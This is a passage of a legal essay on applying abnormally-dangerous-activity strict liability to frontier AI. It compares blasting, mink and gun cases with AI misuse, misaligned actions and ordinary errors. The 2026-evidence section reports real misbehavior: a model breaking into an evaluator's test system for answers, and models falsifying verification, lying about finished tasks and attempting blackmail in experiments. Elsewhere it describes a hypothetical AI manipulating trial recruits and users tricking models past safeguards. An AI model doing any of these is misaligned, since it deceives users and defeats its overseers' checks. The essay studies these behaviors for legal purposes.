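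In other cases the strength of the blast matters only as evidence of what caused the damage. The Beckstroms sued a blasting contractor over cracks in their new house in Honolulu. The contractor's expert, a Harvard seismologist, repeated the largest blast and testified that stamping a foot on the sidewalk outside the house shook the ground ten times as much. The Hawaii Supreme Court said that a jury did not have to believe this, and noted that a rock from the blasting had landed on a neighbor's roof. If a jury believed the expert, the Beckstroms would lose because the blasting had not cracked the house, but if it found that weak vibrations had cracked it, the contractor would have to pay.

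*Dyer* supports treating strength in this way. The Dyers' basement floor sank as much as three inches during a year when the company set off more than a hundred blasts, the closest about 100 feet away. Only six blasts exceeded the federal guidelines for safe vibration, and only slightly. According to the Dyers' expert, even blasting within the guidelines can damage a house that stands on loosely packed fill, as theirs may have. The court took this as a reason for strict liability, because it meant that careful blasting can still do damage.

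Section 524A of the Second Restatement bars strict liability only when the plaintiff's *activity* is abnormally sensitive, as mink breeding is. Living in a house on loose fill is an ordinary activity, so the bar does not apply, even though the house is unusually easy to damage. If a blast threw a rock through a laboratory window and ruined an extremely delicate experiment, the laboratory might lose its claim for the experiment even though flying debris caused the harm.

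English courts apply a similar rule in nuisance. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Falcons* (2026), the textbook case is *Robinson v. Kilvert* (1889), in which heat from a neighbor's premises affected very delicate papermaking but would not have affected ordinary papermaking. The Court of Appeal's *Thomas v Nicholas* (2026) concerned falcon breeders who lost three birds and some eggs, together worth £258,000, because of loud noise and visual disturbance on neighboring land. The neighbors argued that falcon breeding is a sensitive trade. The breeders replied that their birds were oversensitive only in the breeding season, and that the man responsible for the disturbance had known this. The three appeal judges each gave a different answer. The case was about nuisance and negligence, not strict liability, but the disagreement suggests that "abnormally sensitive" is no easier to define than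 the covered risk.

The Third Restatement also limits strict liability according to who the victim is. Under § 24(a), which Simons discusses, strict liability does not protect people who came into contact with the activity to benefit from it. If a zoo's tiger escapes and attacks a neighbor, the zoo is strictly liable. If it attacks a visitor, the visitor has to prove negligence, even though a tiger attack is within the risk of keeping tigers. The same applies to a homeowner who asks a contractor to blast on the homeowner's own land. Users of an AI product would have to address this rule before arguing about the covered risk.

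### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

*Luthringer* shows how courts divide questions between judge and jury. R. L. Moore, an exterminator, released cyanide gas in the basement of commercial buildings in Sacramento around midnight. Albert Luthringer arrived the next morning to open the pharmacy upstairs and collapsed. The trial judge told the jury that Moore's use of the gas was ultrahazardous as a matter of law, and the California Supreme Court agreed that the judge decides whether an activity is ultrahazardous.

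The judge then gave the jury the first Restatement's limit, that the harm must result "from that which makes the activity ultra-hazardous". This would have meant little to most jurors, so the judge also explained what it meant in this case. Unless Luthringer was himself at fault, the jury had to find for him if Moore should have realized that escaping gas was likely to harm people nearby, and if the gas had reached the pharmacy and harmed Luthringer. The judge thus described the covered risk as people nearby breathing the gas and left the jury to decide whether that had happened. The jury found for Luthringer, who eventually received $10,000.

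The plaintiff has to prove that these facts are more likely than not true. In *Dyer*, the Maine court adopted strict liability but sent the case back because the Dyers still had to prove both that this particular blasting was abnormally dangerous and that it had damaged their house. California's current jury instruction for trespass by dangerous activities, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2001. Trespass* (2026), likewise requires the plaintiff to prove that the activity caused something to enter the property.

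Courts differ on whether judges or juries decide what the covered risk includes. In the mink cases, appellate judges decided themselves that fright was outside it. The *Galbreath* court let the jury decide whether the repairman was within the area of foreseeable danger. A foreseeability test therefore both widens the risk and gives more of the decision to jurors, who will have heard a great deal about the victim's injuries before they decide.

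### The objection that courts choose the description to fit the result

If the wording of the risk determines whether an accident falls within it, a court can decide who should win and then word the risk to give that result. The judges in *Galbreath* came close to accusing other courts of this. They called the line between damage from debris or concussion and other damage "false and fictional", and thought that courts used such lines to bring in public policy at an arbitrary point. The horse cases support their criticism, because a court doesn't have to describe the danger of a horse that bites people as biting.

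The covered risk is best described by the court's reasons for classing the activity as abnormally dangerous. In *Luthringer*, the court had evidence that the fumigation gas is deadly in small amounts, that it passes through cracks and even some walls, that a fumigator can rarely seal a building completely, and that only three operators in Sacramento had a license to use such gas. These reasons all concern people breathing escaped gas, so no honest summary of them would cover a tenant who tripped over the fumigator's equipment.

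Matching also discourages plaintiffs from choosing a very wide description, because the risk they describe must still pass the test for abnormal danger. If a pedestrian described the risk of hauling dynamite as "being hit by a truck or blown up", the first half would come from driving trucks, which is common and gives no reason to treat dynamite haulers differently from anyone else. Similarly, a mink rancher would have to show not just that blasting frightens animals, but that this danger is serious enough to class blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity.

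Gillam would use the foreseeability test to avoid the problem, and claims that the test would also exclude the pedestrian. That is hard to believe, since anyone who runs a fleet of trucks can foresee that one may eventually hit somebody. To exclude the pedestrian, a court would have to ask what is foreseeable *because the cargo is dynamite*, so it would still have to decide what the covered risk is.

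The reply works less well when a court has given no reasons for strict liability, or has more than one. According to *Dyer*, most states simply hold blasters liable whenever causation is established. *Beckstrom* shows how a second reason can matter. The contractor there pointed out that the first Restatement treated blasting as ultrahazardous partly because nobody could predict the results of an explosion, and argued that modern seismology had made them predictable. The court rejected the argument. But if unpredictability is a reason for strict liability, a rancher could argue that a strange reaction among mink is a good example of it, whereas the rancher loses if the reason is explosive force. Two courts could therefore agree that an activity is abnormally dangerous, each describe the risk honestly, and still disagree about which harms strict liability covers.

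The problem is worse for a new activity, because no earlier court has stated the reasons. The first plaintiff will propose reasons that fit their own injury, and the judge will already know the injury when deciding whether to accept those reasons. A court can guard against this by asking whether it would give the same reasons if the victim had suffered a different harm.

To decide whether strict liability covers a particular harm from AI, a court would need to ask:

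1. For what reasons is this AI activity abnormally dangerous?
2. Did the harm come from the feature those reasons identify, or could a system without that feature have caused it just as easily?
3. If events took an unexpected course, was the harm still of the expected kind?
4. Did another person's act come between the developer's conduct and the harm, and was that act innocent, careless or deliberate?
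5. Was the victim's own activity abnormally sensitive, or was the victim using the system for their own benefit?

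## Three accounts of what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous

No court has yet given reasons for treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, and a court that did so would most likely draw on the reasons that advocates of strict liability give. Their arguments support three descriptions of the risk that strict liability would cover. Under the capability description, the danger comes from specific abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass harm. Under the control description, it comes from developers' inability to reliably predict or control what their systems do. Under the broad description, using or releasing advanced AI is abnormally dangerous as a whole, however the harm comes about. Most advocates draw on more than one description, often without saying which harms they would exclude.

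### Dangerous capabilities

Ramakrishnan states the capability description most precisely, but argues against it. Under this proposal, a developer would be strictly liable only for harm that results from the abilities that make releasing its model abnormally dangerous. The ability to design new pathogens without human help would count, but the ability to send e-mail very efficiently would not, even though someone spreading malware could use it to reach many more computers.

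The restriction exists because useful abilities can also help criminals. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the funds. If developers were strictly liable for every crime their models made easier, this model's developer would have to pay for the theft because the model taught programming well. The capability description avoids that result because teaching people to program is not abnormally dangerous.

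Porcaro argues that guardrails will always leave some risk to digital infrastructure, and the argument is mostly about models' ability to break into computer systems. Models are getting better at this partly because developers train them on cybersecurity tasks. Porcaro thinks guardrails cannot be perfect because models accept any text as input and can respond differently to the same text, and because the field is changing quickly. This account describes the risk about as specifically as "debris and concussion" describes the risk of blasting.

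One legal difficulty is that an ability does no harm until someone uses it. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), in which the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself", a test that the misuse of a gun does not meet. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI differs from guns because developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses and allow good ones, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder.

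That is a good reason to expect more of AI developers than of gun makers, but it does not by itself support *strict* liability. If safeguards could reliably separate good uses from bad, a careful developer could remove the risk, and negligence law would be enough. The argument for strict liability works only if developers can build safeguards but cannot make them reliable. The danger then comes from both what the model can do and the developer's weak control over it.

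### Systems that their makers cannot control

Weil's own proposal centers on weak control. Courts would treat "creating powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand" as abnormally dangerous. The developer would then be liable for all foreseeable harm arising from the activity's inherent danger, just as the owner of a pet tiger is liable when the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with severe side effects. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them become very ill. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. Weil also warns that the best available safeguards might not stop someone from misusing a model to shut down a city's power grid or launch a bioweapon attack.

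Weil thinks negligence law is inadequate because courts usually ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had done the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released a poorly understood system at all. If the developer had done the tests and someone then got around the guardrails to run a massive internet scam, Weil expects the developer would not be liable, even if its engineers had known the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

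Liability can be limited to foreseeable harm even when the complaint is that nobody can predict what the system will do, because people can foresee a kind of harm without knowing when or how it will happen. The owner of a tiger knows that it may attack someone, though not whom or on what day. Similarly, a developer could foresee that a capable system may deceive people to finish a task without foreseeing the particular incident.

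The scam is harder to classify. The engineers understood quite well that the guardrails might fail, but they had no way to prevent it. A court could call that a lack of control. It could also say that the scam was ordinary fraud with a new tool, and that the model wrote exactly what its user asked for. Weil's phrase "do not understand" fits the clinical trial much better than the scam. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

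Desai's Factkeepers article supports a narrower form of the control description, because its main example is a system that escapes from where its developer meant to keep it. The article begins with lawsuits of a different sort. In one, filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, and that this led to her death. ChatGPT had not escaped, since OpenAI had offered it to the public. If escape is what makes AI abnormally dangerous, her parents would need another claim, such as strict product liability, which Desai also discusses. Desai may be content with this, since the article's goal is to restrain "the risky parts of the AI industry" while leaving people the tools they want.

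### Henson's health-management tool

Henson would make unpredictability part of the legal test. Henson applies the six factors of § 520 to a program that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study of 49,618 patients found that the program was less likely to choose Black patients than white patients, even when the Black patients were sicker. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need, but less money had been spent on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care.

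Henson concludes that three of the factors favor strict liability because the risk of harm is high, the harm is likely to be great, and reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The other three are less favorable because programs of this kind assess about 200 million Americans a year, hospitals are the right place for them, and they are valuable when they work. Henson therefore proposes a test for AI that drops common usage and location and adds the "inability to foresee harms" even with reasonable care. A court that found this factor present would not have to consider the rest.

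The program is a weak example of a risk that care cannot remove. Its manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients, worked with the researchers to make the program predict health as well as cost, and reduced the bias by 84%. Henson takes the remaining 16% as evidence that some risk is unavoidable, and estimates very roughly that it could harm almost four million Black patients a year. But 16% is the share of the measured bias that remained, not the share of Black patients harmed. A single change removed most of the bias, which suggests that the manufacturer could have avoided much of it from the start. Henson accepts that a court might find this harm foreseeable, because cost is such a poor measure of need. The program is also a narrow scoring tool, very different from a frontier model.

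A hypothetical bone scanner supports Henson's argument better. It learns to recognize patients' race from the images, without being given any information about race, and then misdiagnoses Black patients more often. The example is plausible because researchers have found that AI can identify a patient's race from X-rays, and they could not explain how. A careful manufacturer might well have missed the danger.

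Making unforeseeability a reason for strict liability has two problems. First, Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a *foreseeable* risk, so a developer could use Henson's new factor as a defense. A plaintiff would have to argue, as with the tiger, that the general danger was foreseeable even though the details were not. Second, this reason covers almost any surprising mistake. Henson says that strict liability should not apply to all AI harms, and would limit it to abnormally dangerous uses of AI that injure people, land or belongings. But a fatal misdiagnosis injures a person, and on Henson's test the use of the diagnostic tool would be abnormally dangerous if its makers could not have foreseen such mistakes.

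### Advanced AI as a whole

Porcaro's proposed liability is much broader than the reasons for it. It would cover "harm that results from testing or using an AI model", and the victim could collect the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. Porcaro expects the first case to involve a data breach or a scam that relies partly on a model running on a hosting company's servers. The breach fits Porcaro's concern about digital infrastructure, but the scam may not, because a scammer may need only persuasive writing. A court that adopted Porcaro's reasons should therefore hold the company strictly liable for the breach but not for the scam, unless it found another reason to include it.

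One account is that AI harms are hard to prove under other liability rules. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which criticizes calls for "across-the-board strict liability", describes the reasoning that it is unclear in what sense a self-driving car could be negligent, or how a victim could prove a defect in a network of billions of inscrutable numbers. This argument supports the broad description, because it applies to whatever harm the system causes. But difficulty of proof does not show that a system is dangerous. A system that recommends songs can be just as inscrutable, and nobody thinks it abnormally dangerous. Explosions also destroy evidence, but that would not justify strict liability for blasting if flying rock were harmless.

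Under the broad description, a court must also treat very different activities as one. Ramakrishnan points out that building fully autonomous agents might do more harm than good, while releasing an advanced medical model is probably beneficial overall. If both count as "using advanced AI", the court has to judge them together, and the millions of ordinary uses will make the average risk look small. The common-usage objection is also strongest against the broad description. A plaintiff injured by an autonomous agent would do better to describe the activity more narrowly.

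The broad description is simpler to apply. Porcaro notes that it would spare judges and juries from studying cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. Under a narrower description, the court still has to do some of that work, because it must decide which abilities are dangerous enough or what counts as a loss of control.

### Where a dangerous capability begins

Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can say clearly which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Suppose a model can, by itself, carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure that could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage. If that ability is abnormally dangerous, is the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code also abnormally dangerous? What about flaws in simple code?

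Ramakrishnan sees only a difference in degree of risk between these abilities. Carrying out whole attacks is more likely to lead to serious harm than finding flaws in sophisticated code, which is riskier than finding flaws in simple code. A developer therefore needs a stronger justification for releasing a model with the more dangerous abilities. That is a judgment about how much caution a release requires. Courts already make such judgments openly in negligence cases, and on this view strict liability for dangerous capabilities would raise the same questions under another name.

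Part of this objection would apply to any abnormally dangerous activity. Explosives range from dynamite to firecrackers with no natural dividing line, and the Massachusetts court that considered varnolene doubted whether it was dangerous enough for strict liability. Under Section 520, courts consider how likely and how serious the harm is, which are both matters of degree. Strict liability also differs from negligence in what must be proved. Once a court decides that an ability is dangerous enough to count, the developer pays for the harm that results from it, whereas a negligence plaintiff must also show that this particular release, with these particular safeguards, was unreasonable.

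Defenders of the proposal can also reply that developers and legislatures already draw such lines. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test, among other things, whether their models "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send questions on some topics to a less capable model. OpenAI lets people verify their identity to use its models for potentially high-risk cybersecurity work. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of highly destructive capabilities.

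These examples show that workable lines are possible, but not that courts could adopt them unchanged. Anthropic can block too much because a mistake usually means only that someone gets a weaker answer. In court, the same mistake could make a developer pay enormous damages or leave a victim with nothing. OpenAI's program distinguishes between users rather than abilities, treating the same skill as acceptable for a verified security researcher but not for an anonymous stranger. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that the danger depends on the circumstances. If courts treated a developer's list of dangerous capabilities as an admission, developers would also have a reason to keep their lists short.

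The harm-within-the-risk limit makes the problem smaller because a court doesn't need to classify every ability in advance. It can ask whether a model without the clearly dangerous ability would have been just as useful in causing the particular harm before it. Suppose a criminal uses a powerful model only to find a simple flaw in a clinic's booking software that any cheap scanning tool would have found. Even if the model can carry out whole attacks, the harm does not result from that ability. It would if the model planned the attack and carried it out from start to finish. Cases involving flaws in sophisticated code remain difficult, because few other tools can find such flaws and a person still has to turn the discovery into an attack.

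Ramakrishnan has a further objection that would hold even if the line were clear, which is that defenders can use the same skills as attackers. Once many models can attack computer systems, publishing another one might help attackers a little and defenders a lot, though Ramakrishnan calls this an open empirical question. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for the defense. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarizes an economic model in which compensating the targets of attacks weakens their defenses and raises attackers' profits, so the best level of liability has to balance several effects. These arguments are specific to hacking skills, and they have little force against strict liability for the ability to design new pathogens, unless that ability turns out to be equally useful for stopping them.

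### How much risk remains after reasonable care

Anyone defending one of the three descriptions has to show that serious risk remains when developers are careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Evidence from 2026 gives good reason to think that some risk remains, but is less informative about its size.

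The OpenAI breaches of July 2026 are weaker evidence than they appear. Porcaro calls them a "perfect example", but also says that OpenAI was testing the model with few safeguards. If so, the breaches show what can happen when a developer is careless, which is a reason to sue for negligence. Porcaro also mentions a more useful incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. During a test of hacking ability, a model tried to break into the institute's testing system to find the answers to an impossible task. Simple carelessness is a less likely explanation there, because the institute specializes in such tests.

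A May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests why this happens. According to passages Ramakrishnan quotes, developers often train models with automated graders, which can reward a model for exploiting flaws in the grader. Companies told METR they had seen problems such as models "falsifying verification", lying to users about whether a task was finished, and taking "reckless excessive measures" to complete difficult tasks. None of this amounts to a serious physical injury. In artificial experiments, models have also resorted to blackmail and attempted murder, but Ramakrishnan notes that researchers disagree about what those experiments mean.

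Models may become more prone to deception as developers train them on long tasks that reward strategic planning, according to theoretical arguments that Ramakrishnan finds compelling. Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 risk report, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that highly complex training tasks might one day directly encourage models to seek power, but said that it was not currently using the kinds of tasks that plausibly could.

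Each side in a lawsuit could use this evidence. A developer would emphasize the lack of serious physical injuries, since § 20 requires a highly significant risk of physical harm. A plaintiff would reply that models behave this way even though some developers spend heavily on preventing it, so a more capable model could be far more dangerous even with the same precautions. The plaintiff would have a stronger case under § 520, which treats the severity of the possible harm as a separate factor from its likelihood. Under either section, the plaintiff would rely partly on a prediction about how more capable models will behave. The evidence concerns only models that act against their developers' intentions, so it does not help show that misuse or ordinary errors make frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

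The evidence on misuse is less direct. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage if there were no safeguards. This indicates how much risk the safeguards must remove, but not how much remains with them in place. Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety "are the subject of original scientific research". If experts are still working out which precautions work, following current practice may leave a lot of risk. Henson quotes a comment to the Second Restatement under which a developer may also be negligent merely for carrying on an activity whose value does not justify its risk. That would reduce the need for strict liability, but Weil doubts that courts would ask so broad a question.

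### Which harms each description covers

The table applies the three descriptions to three kinds of harm. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. A misaligned action is harmful conduct by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. An ordinary error occurs when an AI system tries to do its task and gets it wrong. The answers assume that a court has accepted the relevant description, and they are provisional because no court has done so.

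| Harm | Capability description | Control description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Covered if a dangerous ability contributed | Doubtful | Covered |
| Misaligned action | Covered if the system used a dangerous ability | Covered | Covered |
| Ordinary error | Rarely covered | Doubtful | Covered |

Under the capability description, strict liability covers misuse when someone uses the model's knowledge of pathogens to make a weapon, but not when they use its writing skills for a scam. It covers a misaligned action if the system disables a power grid by hacking, but probably not if it lies to people to get them to join a drug trial. It does not cover a mistaken diagnosis, which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but it might cover a model's mistake if it is asked to design a harmless virus and designs a deadly one.

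Misaligned actions are the clearest case under the control description, because the system does something its developer did not want and could not reliably prevent. Misuse is a doubtful case, because it involves a loss of control only if the user got past the developer's safeguards. Ordinary errors are also doubtful. No developer can predict every mistake, which suggests a lack of control, but a plausible wrong diagnosis may reflect only the difficulty of medicine, as it may when a human doctor makes it.

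The broad description covers misuse regardless of what the user wanted or which ability they used. It covers misaligned actions without requiring proof of why the system acted as it did. It also covers ordinary errors, most of which come from everyday uses that pose no abnormal danger, and this is a large part of why a court is unlikely to accept the description.

The Second Restatement leaves open whether strict liability applies when a third person deliberately causes the harm, and all three answers on misuse depend on that question. A court could also accept both the capability and the control descriptions, as Weil's examples suggest. Strict liability would then cover harm from either risk, as long as each is serious enough on its own to make the activity abnormally dangerous.

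## Weapons made or used with AI help

Suppose a court decides that releasing a model is abnormally dangerous because the model can design new pathogens. Someone then uses it to design one and releases the pathogen in a city, making thousands of people ill. The court based its decision on the risk of this kind of disaster, so under the capability description the harm fits the covered risk as closely as injury from flying rock fits the risk of blasting. The developer's remaining defense would be that the attacker's choice to do harm relieves the developer of liability.

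### What the limit excludes in a weapons case

Strict liability would still not cover all the harm this attacker causes. If chemicals in the attacker's kitchen catch fire and burn down the apartment next door, the fire has nothing to do with disease, and a careless hobbyist could have started it. Suppose instead that the attacker gives up on the pathogen and uses the model to write a convincing threat, and several people break bones when a crowd flees a train station. Any model that writes well could have produced the threat. The injured people are in much the same position as the mink ranchers, because the harm in both cases resulted from fear.

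Harm from an accidental release is still within the covered risk, even if the sequence of events was unexpected. If the pathogen escapes from the attacker's kitchen a week before the planned attack and infects the neighbors, they suffer the harm that made the model dangerous, although nobody meant it to happen then. The same is true of a chemical weapon that leaks on the way to its target.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify because the same skill can cause very different kinds of loss. If a model breaks into a hospital's systems and patients die because their treatment stops, the harm is physical and falls within any description of the risk that includes attacks on critical infrastructure. If the model uses the same skill to steal money, the dangerous ability caused the loss, but strict liability may not cover that kind of loss. Both Restatement tests concern harm to people and property.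 Ramakrishnan adds that a claim over a theft from a bank might be limited by the economic-loss rule, which restricts what people can recover in tort for purely financial losses.

### When the system does what its user asks

The control description fits misuse less well, because the system may do just what its user wants. Weil's pet tiger bites the neighbor without being told to. A model that designs a pathogen on request is more like a dangerous guard dog that injures someone by obeying a thief's order to attack.

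A victim's best answer is that when a user tricks a model into helping despite its training to refuse, the model acts against its developer's intentions, even though the user gets the expected result. Weil argues that even the best current safeguards may not prevent this, so reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

That answer works only when a safeguard has failed. Suppose a developer lets verified biologists use a model without the usual restrictions, and one of them uses it to make a weapon. The model answered a biologist's questions, as its developer intended. The developer misjudged the biologist, as a laboratory can misjudge someone it hires.

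Published weights raise another problem, since the developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. The developer has lost control over the users, but the model itself may still behave quite predictably. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with a model whose weights it published, even if the user has modified it somewhat. The capability description supports this conclusion better than Weil's emphasis on systems that nobody understands.

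### The improper-use objection

The main objection to strict liability for misuse is that the danger lies in what the attacker does with the model, not in supplying it. The leading example is the Oregon Supreme Court's *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985). An inmate shot Irving Burkett in the head during a jail break in July 1982, using a handgun small enough to wear as a belt-buckle ornament. Burkett and others sued the manufacturers. After a federal court dismissed their claims for negligence and strict product liability, they argued that designing, making and marketing such guns was an abnormally dangerous activity, and their complaint addressed all six factors of § 520.

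The federal court asked the Oregon judges whether making and selling the guns was abnormally dangerous and, if so, whether the inmate's crime relieved the manufacturers of liability. The judges held that it was not abnormally dangerous, so they did not have to decide the second question.

Oregon had already imposed strict liability for blasting, burning fields, storing natural gas and spraying herbicide from the air. All of these can hurt people while the defendant is doing them. Making a gun seems comparably dangerous only if one considers what a buyer may do with it. The judges suggested that *using* a small, easily concealed handgun might arguably qualify for strict liability, but the plaintiffs had not sued over that use. They also quoted a federal appeals judge, John Minor Wisdom, who thought § 519 was meant for activities that can directly injure people nearby, such as storing dynamite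 in a city.

The Delaware Superior Court also said in *Hammond v. Colt Indus. Operating Corp.* (1989) that Delaware courts have refused to extend strict liability to the sale of a product, even when the plaintiff calls it inherently dangerous. A comment to § 20 of the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, likewise attributes the danger of guns to "their improper use" rather than their sale.

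The wording of § 20 strengthens the objection. The activity must remain highly risky even when "all actors" take reasonable care. Someone who releases a pathogen on purpose is not taking reasonable care, so on a literal reading the risk of such attacks does not count.

The objection is weaker when a model runs on its developer's own servers. A gun maker has finished its work before anyone fires the gun. When a user asks a hosted model to plan a cyberattack, the developer's computers do the planning and may also carry out the attack. The developer is then more like a blasting company that sets off charges wherever its customers ask. *Burkett* left open whether a dangerous use could be abnormally dangerous, and a plaintiff could argue that the developer unknowingly takes part in the use here.

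The objection also does not fit stolen weights. Ramakrishnan points out that developers can enable misuse by failing to protect their weights from insiders and outside attackers, including hostile states. A developer whose weights are stolen was keeping something dangerous rather than supplying it, which is closer to Judge Wisdom's example of the dynamite store.

### Misuse as a reason for strict liability

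*Burkett* is about whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, not which harms strict liability covers. If a court accepts the improper-use objection, it will not class the release of a model as abnormally dangerous, and the question of which harms are covered will not arise. But if a court does class the release as abnormally dangerous *because* people may use the model for mass killing, then mass killing is the covered risk, and the developer cannot argue that improper use falls outside it.

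Geistfeld's *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* (2001) makes the fullest argument for counting misuse from the start. Geistfeld, whom the American Law Institute later put in charge of drafting its AI project, thinks the courts contradict themselves. In negligence cases, they accept that some people will predictably commit crimes, and they hold others liable for making those crimes possible. For example, a store that sells a pistol to an escaped convict in violation of the registration laws can be liable for the deaths that follow. In strict liability cases, the same courts assume that everyone takes reasonable care, which implies that there are no gun crimes, even though criminals in the United States used guns in more than a million murders, assaults, robberies and rapes in 1993.

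Geistfeld adds that product liability would make no sense if courts looked only at making and selling the product. A defective car is harmless until someone drives it, but its manufacturer is liable because it could foresee that someone would drive it.

Geistfeld limits this argument by asking whether the victim can collect from the user. Without that limit, it could make everyone who supplies something dangerous strictly liable, including the company that sells dynamite to a blaster. The blaster is already strictly liable and can usually pay, so there is little reason to pursue the seller as well. A gunman often escapes or has no money, which leaves the seller as the only realistic defendant. By this test, an AI developer is more like the gun seller, because a terrorist may die in the attack, the police may never identify a foreign hacker, and neither could pay for mass harm.

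Even so, Geistfeld would probably not impose strict liability on gun makers. Strict liability would raise the price of guns for people who buy them to protect themselves, and tort law already favors self-defense. For example, a person who reasonably shoots at an attacker and accidentally hits a bystander does not have to pay the bystander.

Cyber defenders also need hacking skills, a use roughly comparable to self-defense. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, that security experts generally think the benefits of publishing security tools outweigh the harm. Vaccine researchers may need a model that can design pathogens, but ordinary people do not need one to protect themselves. Geistfeld's reasoning therefore supports strict liability for biological attacks more clearly than for cyberattacks.

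The argument also works better under § 520 than under § 20. Under § 520, courts consider whether "the exercise of reasonable care" can eliminate the risk, and Geistfeld reads this to mean the care that people take in practice under the threat of a negligence suit. Section 20 is hard to read that way because it assumes care by all actors, and Geistfeld criticized an earlier draft for this reason. Gun cases also offer the argument little support, since courts had uniformly rejected strict liability for making and distributing handguns by the time Geistfeld wrote. Weil notes that a 2005 federal statute protects gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes that others commit with their products, so later gun cases reflect that statute as well as the common law.

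A plaintiff who wins this argument must still address whether a deliberate crime relieves someone earlier in the causal chain of liability, a question that both the Oregon judges and the Second Restatement left open.

### Useful skills in criminal hands

A model can be abnormally dangerous and still help a criminal in a way unrelated to that danger. Ramakrishnan's two examples, the programming tutor and the program that sends bulk e-mail, both end in computer crime. A model that is good at hacking may well have both skills, so to decide either case a court has to ask which skill the criminal used, not just whether the model is dangerous.

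A criminal who already has working malware might use the model to e-mail it to a million computers instead of ten thousand. The model has made the attack a hundred times bigger, but a mailing program with no hacking ability could have done the same. Under the capability description, strict liability therefore does not cover the extra damage, however large it is. If the model also wrote the malware, strict liability does apply, because the damage came from the model's dangerous ability and the e-mails were only the means of delivery.

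The case of the tutor is harder, because its student could not have broken into the crypto wallet without the lessons. If the lessons were in ordinary programming, a good teacher or textbook might have led to the same theft. If the model also taught the student how to find and exploit flaws in wallet software, its knowledge of hacking contributed to the theft, and the result depends on whether the court counts that knowledge as dangerous. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can make such distinctions clearly.

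Ramakrishnan gives two reasons for not holding a developer strictly liable for all misuse. First, the developer would have to foresee crimes in every field where people use its model, whereas the maker of a narrow diagnostic tool has to think only about medicine. This wide range of uses also makes the risk hard to insure. Second, strict liability would give the developer a reason to refuse useful requests.

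Victims of misuse outside the limit could still sue for negligence. Courts restrict even those claims when the defendant sold something ordinary. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid license. But Ramakrishnan calls the view that AI developers should never be liable for misuse, which some people in the industry seem to hold, "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." In a negligence case, a court could let a jury decide whether a developer who ignored an obvious warning is liable, and dismiss a claim where the model gave a reasonable answer to an ordinary question. Under strict liability, the court could not make that distinction once the harm fell within the covered risk.

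### How much difference the model made

To show that a harm resulted from a model's dangerous ability, a victim needs evidence of what the ability added. Evidence that the ability exists is much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ramakrishnan thinks models have arguably overtaken all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Such evidence would help to show that releasing the model is dangerous, but not that a particular attacker needed it.

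How much an attacker gains from AI depends partly on what the attacker could already do. Porcaro mentions a case that Anthropic made public in November 2025, in which state-backed hackers used Claude to try to break into US government computers. With a government's support, they may have had other ways to do much of the same work. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That report is more useful to a plaintiff, because a novice is less likely to succeed alone.

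A controlled trial can measure how much a model changes novices' average success rate at a dangerous task by giving some of them the model and others only the internet. The size of the difference matters because a plaintiff must prove causation on the balance of probabilities. Suppose 4 of every 100 people complete the task without the model and 10 of every 100 complete it with the model. If the model never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded, 6 of the 10 successes are due to it, and a victim of such an attacker could argue that the model probably made the difference. If only 6 in 100 succeeded with the model, it would account for 2 of the 6 successes, and the victim would need other evidence. On these assumptions, the average alone is enough only if the model more than doubles the success rate.

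In practice, the attacker's chat logs may matter more than any average. They can show whether the attacker was stuck on a particular step, asked the model about it and used the answer, or whether the attacker ignored the answer or already knew it.

Developers can also argue that the attacker would have used something else. Geistfeld thinks this argument often defeats negligence claims against gun sellers, because a criminal turned away by a careful dealer will usually find a gun elsewhere, so the seller's carelessness made no difference. Geistfeld expects strict liability to avoid the problem, because the plaintiff no longer has to show that a particular precaution would have prevented the crime. But if several equally capable models were available, an AI developer could still argue that releasing its own made no difference. That argument would be strong for common hacking skills and weak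 for an ability that only one company's model has.

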